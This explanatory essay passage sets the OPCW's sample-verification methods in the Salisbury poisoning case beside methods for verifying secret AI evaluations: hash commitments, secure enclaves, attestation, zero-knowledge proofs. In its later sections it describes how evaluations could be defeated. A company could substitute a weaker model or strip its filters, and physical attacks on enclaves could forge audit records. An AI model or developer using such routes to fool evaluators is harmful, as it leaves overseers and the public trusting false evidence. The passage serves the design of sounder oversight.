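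Under the rules for such visits, other countries could see the report only if Britain agreed, so a government could withhold an unwelcome result. Britain said before the results arrived that it would prefer to share the report, which made withholding it later much harder.

### From the street to the laboratory

The full team worked in Britain from 21 to 23 March. It took blood from the three patients and collected samples at places where the poison might remain, using only its own equipment. It also took portions of samples that British officials had collected earlier, to check Porton Down's analysis.

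The team brought its sealed samples to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands on 23 March. Staff divided them in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion of each. They sent the environmental samples to two outside laboratories and the blood samples to two others.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Inspectors take their own samples and check each patient's photo identification | Officials supplying altered samples or someone else's blood |
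| Chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each sample, with seals | Swapping or tampering on the way |
| Splitting each sample | A dispute that nobody can resolve because the only sample has gone |
| Two laboratories for each type of sample | One laboratory's mistake or bias |
| Keeping the laboratories' names secret, even from member states | Governments putting pressure on them |
| A control sample, to which the OPCW has added a known chemical | A laboratory missing something that is there |
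| A blank, which contains no such chemical | A laboratory reporting something that is not there |

The blind samples work because the laboratory can't tell which vial is which, just as the scorers in the sixty-flaw test would not know which model had produced an exploit. The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes how staff prepared controls and blanks that looked the same as the real sample and packed one vial of each for every laboratory. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States all identified the chemical in the control and reported nothing in the blank. They also agreed on the main chemical in the real sample, but one laboratory concentrated the sample further and found a second chemical. Competent laboratories can report different results because one analyses the sample more thoroughly, which is another reason to use more than one.

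Blinding was probably less effective for the Salisbury samples than in an ordinary inspection, because May had said publicly that the poison was a Novichok. A chemist who found one would know which vial had come from Salisbury, but could not have guessed what the OPCW had put in the control.

Only laboratories that pass regular proficiency tests can do this work. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification* describes how the organisers add several chemicals to the test samples at 1 to 50 parts per million, often with diesel fuel or other substances that make them harder to find. A laboratory that misidentifies one chemical fails. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation may then suspend or withdraw the laboratory's designation, and the laboratory can't receive real samples in the meantime. The evaluators of AI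 models described earlier face no comparable requirements.

The chain of custody began only when the inspectors took their samples. By then, British authorities had controlled the contaminated sites for more than two weeks, and the patients were in a British hospital. Seals that show nobody interfered with the samples after collection can't rule out that someone had already planted the poison.

### A public summary and a full report

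The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out*, published on 12 April 2018, is less than two pages long. The laboratories found the nerve agent in the environmental samples, and blood tests showed that all three patients had been exposed to it. The results confirmed Britain's identification of the agent and showed that it was highly pure.

The summary does not name the chemical, but the full report, which was open to every member state, gives its name and structure. Peter Wilson, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, said Britain had asked the OPCW to circulate the full report without redactions (Wilson (2018), in *OPCW Executive Council meeting*).

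Russia complained that Britain was hiding the nerve agent's name from the public. *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* (Nebenzia, 2018) collects the Russian speeches and memoranda on the case, including Nebenzia's own as ambassador to the United Nations. One memorandum cites an American handbook that gives the structures of about sixty supposed Novichoks. The handbook weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't eliminate it, since a would-be poisoner could still learn something from official confirmation of which of the sixty is effective.

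The chemical's identity did not stay secret. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, publicly called it A-234. The memorandum in Nebenzia's letter also states that the OPCW had identified a member of the Novichok family that was in an American database from 1998, and an attached list gives the database entry as A-234.

Russia had access to the full report and disputed almost everything else about the case, yet its officials named the same chemical family as Britain. For anyone who could not read the full report, this agreement is stronger evidence than a statement by one of Britain's allies. It was possible only because the accused government could read the restricted report. In the OpenAI monitoring review, only the company received the full version.

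Shulgin nevertheless called it a lie that the OPCW had confirmed a Novichok, because the word does not appear in the report. He may well have been right about the word, an informal name that the treaty doesn't use. But his speech contradicts the memorandum in the same letter on what the OPCW found.

### What the chemistry could not show

The inspectors did not say who had made the poison or who had used it. Wilson conceded that neither Porton Down nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory it came from. Nebenzia was right to stress this, but the public summary contains no finding to support his further claim that the OPCW's analysis confirmed that any suitably equipped laboratory could have made the substance.

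Britain needed evidence beyond the OPCW's analysis to argue that Russia was responsible. Wilson cited intelligence that Russia had made small quantities of Novichoks within the past decade and had investigated putting nerve agents on door handles. Porton Down had found the highest concentrations on the handle of Skripal's front door. Wilson also said that Russian military intelligence had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts in 2013. This was a strong case if the intelligence was accurate, but the OPCW did not test the intelligence, and the public had no way to do so.

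Chemists can sometimes learn where a substance came from by studying its impurities, which may show which ingredients and method the maker used, or whether two samples came from the same batch. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, explains that this is difficult for chemical weapons because incidents are rare, reference data are scarce and governments are reluctant to share what they have. The advisers treat this analysis as one part of a wider investigation.

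The purity of the Salisbury agent probably made its source harder to identify. Wilson reasonably said it suggested a highly sophisticated laboratory, but several countries have one. A purer sample also has fewer impurities to trace. Investigators would have needed a Russian sample to match the agent to a Russian batch, and Russia denied having any.

In a second poisoning, on 30 June, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley were exposed to a nerve agent in nearby Amesbury. Sturgess died on 8 July. The OPCW analysed the contents of a small bottle that police thought suspicious and found the same chemical as in Salisbury, at a concentration of 97–98%. This connects the two poisonings but doesn't establish that the chemical came from the same batch.

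The evidence against particular people came mostly from police work. About 250 detectives reviewed thousands of hours of security camera footage and took more than 1,400 statements. In September prosecutors charged two Russian men, and May told Parliament that both were military intelligence officers. Russia rejected this too. A British public inquiry later found President Putin morally responsible for Sturgess's death, but Britain was also the accuser, and the OPCW has never confirmed the finding.

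### The BZ claim

On 14 April, two days after the summary came out, Lavrov said he had confidentially obtained the findings of one of the laboratories, at Spiez in Switzerland. He claimed that the samples contained traces of BZ and a precursor used to make it. BZ is a drug that temporarily incapacitates people, and the United States had developed it as a weapon. Lavrov said that NATO armies had used it in service and that Russia had never developed it. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reports that he asked why the OPCW had left this out of its report.

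On 18 April, the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the precursor, called 3Q, was in the control sample the OPCW had prepared and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two laboratories had correctly found and reported it. Wilson added that none of the four laboratories had detected BZ in any Salisbury sample.

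A simplified, invented set of vials shows how a genuine laboratory report could give the wrong impression.

| Vial | What the laboratory reports | What the OPCW's key shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-234 | Sample from Salisbury |
| 2 | 3Q | Control |
| 3 | Nothing | Blank |

The laboratory doesn't have the key that identifies the control samples, so it can only report that it found A-234 in one vial and 3Q, a BZ precursor, in another. The 3Q result is a reason to trust the laboratory, because the OPCW had hidden 3Q in that vial. But someone who leaks the report without the key can accurately say that the laboratory found a BZ precursor in the samples it received, and most listeners will assume that all of the samples came from Salisbury.

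The control sample explains the precursor but not Lavrov's claim about BZ itself. The Swiss government doubted that he was quoting a real report. Olivieri Lozano (2018), in *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano Deputy Permanent Representative of Switzerland*, told the OPCW's members that Spiez would not have used the wording Lavrov attributed to it. Lavrov may have misquoted a genuine document, or his source may have misled him, but outsiders would need to see the document to know.

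His medical argument was weak. He said the patients' symptoms fitted BZ better, but he also said BZ's effects last up to four days, and Yulia Skripal was in hospital for five weeks. The blood tests are much better evidence than his reading of the symptoms.

Russia did not accept the OPCW's explanation. The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova as saying that the explanation did not match Russia's analysis of the OPCW's report. Üzümcü had said that the report included the laboratories' detection of 3Q. If so, the OPCW had recorded the detection before Lavrov spoke and could not have invented the control sample in reply. Any member state could check this in its own copy of the report, but the public could not.

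The secrecy rules also slowed the answer. Spiez's contract barred it from confirming or denying that it had taken part. According to Tsoy, a journalist for The Insider, on the day of the speech Spiez could write only that it had no doubt about Porton Down's identification and that the rest was for the OPCW to address. The OPCW, which has a policy of not answering governments' public statements, waited four days for a meeting of its members. The OPCW could have prevented much of the confusion by adding a sentence to its public summary saying that the laboratories had also received control samples and had correctly identified their contents.

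### Russia's other objections

Shulgin said that specialists could not reach a final conclusion without the laboratories' raw data, which he claimed only Britain had received. Wilson said that every member had received the same report as Britain. Üzümcü said that the OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports because they could reveal which laboratories did the work. This is a legitimate reason, but withholding the reports prevents other chemists from checking the analysis. The OPCW might have been able to release the data with identifying details removed.

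Russia had a stronger complaint about the samples, although it did not frame it exactly this way. In an ordinary inspection, the OPCW gives a portion of each sample to the country under inspection. After Salisbury, it gave a portion to Britain, the accuser, and none to Russia. Britain's expert also watched the samples being split. The OPCW was following its rules for a country that asks for help, but those rules are better suited to accidents than to cases where that country is accusing another. The OPCW could have offered to hold a sealed portion for later testing by a laboratory that both governments accepted.

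Russia proposed a joint inquiry with Britain and said it would accept only an investigation that included its own experts. The proposal got six votes in the OPCW's Executive Council and failed. The council was right to reject it, because a suspect who helps run an investigation can delay it or learn what the investigators know. Letting Russia only observe the splitting of the samples would have carried less risk.

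Nebenzia also asked how a chemical that supposedly breaks down in damp conditions could survive outdoors for almost three weeks. His source for the instability was Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet weapons chemist whom Russia dismisses in its memorandum as having no real knowledge of the subject. Earlier the same day, Wilson had told the OPCW's members that its findings showed the chemical was stable.

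In his last technical point, Nebenzia said that one patient's blood sample still contained the intact agent 18 days after the poisoning, and suggested that someone had injected it shortly before the inspectors arrived. Neither the public summary nor Wilson's statement addresses this. Custody records can't rule out an injection, because they begin when the blood was drawn, but Nebenzia offered no evidence of one. A toxicologist with the full laboratory data could judge how surprising the result was and whether the agent's stability was enough to explain it.

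## Testing evidence that the tester may not see

The laboratories' full data would have helped to answer Russia's last objection to the Salisbury findings, but the OPCW would not release it. Evaluators can sometimes test a claim about secret evidence without the owner releasing the evidence. The methods for doing this still require trust, but in a mathematical function, a chipmaker or a physical measurement rather than in the owner.

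### Hash commitments

The simplest method shows whether a document has changed since before a dispute began. The document's owner computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and publishes the hash before any dispute. When the owner eventually reveals the document, anyone can hash it again and compare the two. If even a comma has changed, the hashes will be completely different.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws. The company could describe very few of them because over 99% were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of some of the withheld reports and attack programs. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

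These hashes are 224 bits long. To cheat, Anthropic would have needed two different documents with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than anyone can make. Working backwards from a hash to the document is even harder, unless the document is easy to guess, as Hoskinson's title was.

In the sixty-flaw test of Fable 5 described earlier, the neutral party could hash each flaw separately and give both sides the sixty hashes before the first attempt. Neither side could then accuse the neutral party of swapping in easier or harder flaws. The neutral party could reveal each flaw when its patch came out.

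Governments could use hashes too. If the Commerce Department had published a hash of its technical assessment of Fable 5 on 12 June, it could have proved to a judge months later that the assessment existed before the order and that nobody had rewritten it since. Publishing the hash would have taken almost no effort and revealed no secrets.

Users of this method have to trust the hash function and the date, so someone other than the document's owner needs a copy of the hash from that date. Users can't learn anything about the document's contents from the hash, and Anthropic points out in a footnote that its files could be empty. A party could also hash two contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so the two sides should agree on how many documents each will hash and when each has to reveal them.

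### How secure hardware protects two secrets at once

A hash keeps a test secret only until somebody runs the test. Evaluators who send prompts to a model on a company's servers reveal them to the company, which might train its next model on them, even by accident. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but companies rarely share the weights.

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a record of the software it is running. This is called attestation. A private test of a private model then works as follows:

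1. The company and the evaluator agree on the software and on who will receive the results.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer.
3. The enclave produces a signed set of hashes of its software, and each party checks that they match what it agreed to.
4. The company sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted prompts.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

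The third step works best if anyone can rebuild the software from its published source and get identical hashes, a property Huawei's products lacked.

The nonprofit OpenMined, which writes software for this purpose, rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The rehearsal used only public material. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's, and the test consisted of five rows from a biology dataset.

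### Google's trial with Gemini

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares an ordinary test to an exam whose questions the student may have seen. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

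*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, the kind of chip that does most of the calculation in AI models. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the prompts or answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

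The code that runs a model can be a trade secret as well, but an evaluator needs to know that the code won't copy the prompts and send them out. OpenMined lets a company black out parts of its code, and a program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. Google did not prepare all of Gemini's code for this check because rewriting it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted that some code ran which it could neither read nor check against the list.

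A bigger weakness is that Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested in this trial. The security of an enclave depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not working together against the user. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not reproduce every build of the operating system. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Google's service requires users to trust the company more.

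That is acceptable in a first trial between willing partners, but it would not be in a dispute where officials had accused Google of hiding something. Running the test on a rival's cloud would be better, though Google might not want its weights there, even encrypted.

The trial shows that two organisations can complete such a test, but not how safe Gemini is, because the paper gives no scores. Half of the paper's thirty authors work at Google. The paper puts the loss of speed at under 5%, a figure that comes from NVIDIA engineers and that Trask and colleagues do not seem to have measured themselves. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims that newer chips can run at up to 98% of normal speed, with protection across as many as eight of them. NVIDIA sells the chips, but the two figures are at least consistent. The largest models will need protected clusters of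 many machines, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next.

They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Fable 5 was back on sale in less than three weeks, so a government and a company that started negotiating legal agreements after a ban might still be negotiating when it ended. NIST is already working with OpenMined on private evaluations, so it could prepare standard terms in advance.

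### Attaching an audit to a product

The Google trial protected the test but gave customers no way to check that they were using the model AVERI had tested. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that lets customers check this. An enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model, the test and the result. When a customer later sends a prompt, a second enclave checks that it has loaded the same model and signs its answer to confirm this.

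The Cambridge team built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights are public, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves could not use AI chips, so the model ran on ordinary processors. The team also compressed the model to fit into limited memory, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

| | Compressed model in an enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | 16-bit model on an AI chip |
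|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself made little difference to the results. With 500 questions, chance could easily explain the gap between 51.4% and 52.6%. The larger gap between the compressed and 16-bit models comes from the compression and from differences in how much text each model could process at once.

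The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the prices in the table make it about 48 times. Either way, most of the expense came from not using an AI chip, and the Google trial suggests newer hardware largely solves this problem.

Compression would be a more serious problem in a dispute. The system can prove that someone made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A jailbreak that fails on the compressed copy might work on the product. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version the evaluator examined.

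Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that sceptics can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result less likely, but it also makes the secrets less safe, because breaking a single enclave is enough to leak them.

### What physical attacks do to the guarantee

Someone with physical access to a machine can defeat this kind of protection. SecurityWeek reports that a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The same attack can compromise NVIDIA's protection and let someone run AI work without an enclave. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

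An attacker with the right keys could read the prompts, steal the weights, or forge a valid-looking record of a test that never ran as described. In a dispute, forgery would be the worst of these, because a neutral evaluator who relied on the record would be vouching for false evidence.

The guarantee therefore depends on who has custody of the machine. Google had custody in the Gemini trial, which used the kinds of Intel and NVIDIA technology that the researchers attacked. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the machine. For a disputed finding, the two sides could put the machine in a locked room that neither controls, sealed by both, much as the OPCW sealed its samples. This is less convenient than renting a cloud computer, but it protects against the attacks that researchers have demonstrated.

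Enclaves also can't make up for bad software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a researcher who planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. A reseller then cut off three providers, and one was apparently a company that runs models only on secure hardware.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside them

Arms inspectors faced a version of this problem before AI evaluators did. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to know that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but warhead designs are among the country's most closely guarded secrets. Even a list of properties to check could reveal too much about the design.

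In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using a zero-knowledge test to compare each object with a reference warhead. Such a test convinces someone that a statement is true, in this case that the two objects are the same, without revealing anything else.

The host country fires neutrons through each object at a set of detectors. The counts would normally form a picture of the object's inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads every detector with the opposite of the picture that the reference warhead should produce. If the object matches, the two patterns cancel and every detector shows the same total.

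In a toy example with a single detector, the two sides agree on a total of 10,000 counts. A true warhead adds 3,700, so the host preloads 6,300. Neutron counts vary randomly, with a typical spread equal to the square root of the average, so a matching object gives about 10,000, give or take 100. The inspector already knew the number 10,000, so learns nothing from seeing it. A dummy that adds only 3,330 gives about 9,630, which is low by 3.7 times the typical spread. A true warhead would produce a count that low only about once in 9,000 tries.

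The preload has to vary randomly too. If the host preloaded exactly 6,300 counts every time, only the warhead's 3,700 counts would vary, and the spread would be 61 instead of 100. An inspector who saw enough repetitions could measure that spread and square it to recover the warhead's count.

A dishonest host could try to make the dummy pass by preloading 6,670. But the host has to supply several sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the reference and which on the object.

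| | Reference warhead (adds 3,700) | Dummy (adds 3,330) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest preload (6,300) | 10,000 | 9,630 |
| Altered preload (6,670) | 10,370 | 10,000 |

With one unaltered and one altered detector, the host's cheating goes unnoticed only if the altered one happens to go to the dummy, a 50% chance. Otherwise both totals are wrong. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, the host would succeed about one time in a thousand.

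*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a laboratory demonstration by a Princeton team. The detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. They had no electronics, which the host could have tampered with and the inspector could have used to spy on the preload. The experiment confirmed that the method can tell whether two objects are identical within experimental accuracy.

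In this test, the inspector has to trust the measurement and the random choice of detectors, but not a chipmaker. The host has to trust that nobody sees the preloads. The secrecy protects only an honest host, because a mismatch shows how the object differs from the reference. Even a real warhead might reveal part of its outline if it were placed slightly out of position.

### Proofs that a model gave an answer

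Cryptographers can do something similar for AI models with mathematics alone. The company first commits to its weights with a hash or similar method. For each prompt, it returns the model's answer and a proof, a file showing that the committed weights produced that answer. The evaluator's computer checks the proof without receiving the weights. In principle, this is the strongest guarantee of the three because nobody has to trust a chip or guard a machine.

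However, it protects only the company's secret. The company runs the model itself and sees the prompts, so an evaluator can't safely reuse them.

Producing these proofs is also slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion weights. Each proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. At one proof per prompt, a 500-prompt test would take 54 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would need more than 15 hours per proof. Producing proofs for a test like ExploitGym, in which agents can write millions of words, is not feasible for now.

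The same paper proposes a much faster method. The company commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. But the company must also reveal the weights on that path, so the test is no longer zero-knowledge, and a check of one path could miss cheating elsewhere. This is a reasonable trade-off for a customer who wants to know that a provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model. A company worried about theft may not want to reveal even a few weights, especially if evaluators ask for many checks.

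Other researchers are trying to make full proofs more practical. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, builds them one layer of the model at a time. But secure hardware is currently the only one of these methods that can affordably run a large private test on a commercial model.

### Whether it is the right model, test or warhead

All of these methods can work correctly even when the objects tested are fake. If a country supplies a dummy as the reference warhead and twelve more dummies for dismantling, every detector will show 10,000. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) acknowledges that every such comparison depends on the reference being authentic. Establishing that would take classified knowledge of where a country's warheads have been, and the paper leaves the question open.

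A company could commit to the weights of a less dangerous model than the one it sells and then produce valid proofs about that model. It could also supply the right weights without the classifiers and other filters that surround them. In the Fable 5 dispute, testing the weights alone would not have settled the argument, which was about whether those filters worked. Hashing sixty flaws also does not make them hard enough to reveal a capability gain, so the test itself can be wrong.

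Evidence that the object is the right one has to come from elsewhere. An inspector could ask to take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. An AI evaluator could similarly buy access to the product as an ordinary customer and check that it behaves like the model in the enclave. Public records would also help. Miller explains that auditors can use logs of signed records to check later what ran on a given day, and reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, the kind of service that produces such records.

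None of this would have worked for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. No customers used it, so an evaluator would have had to rely on OpenAI's internal records to know that the company had supplied the right model.
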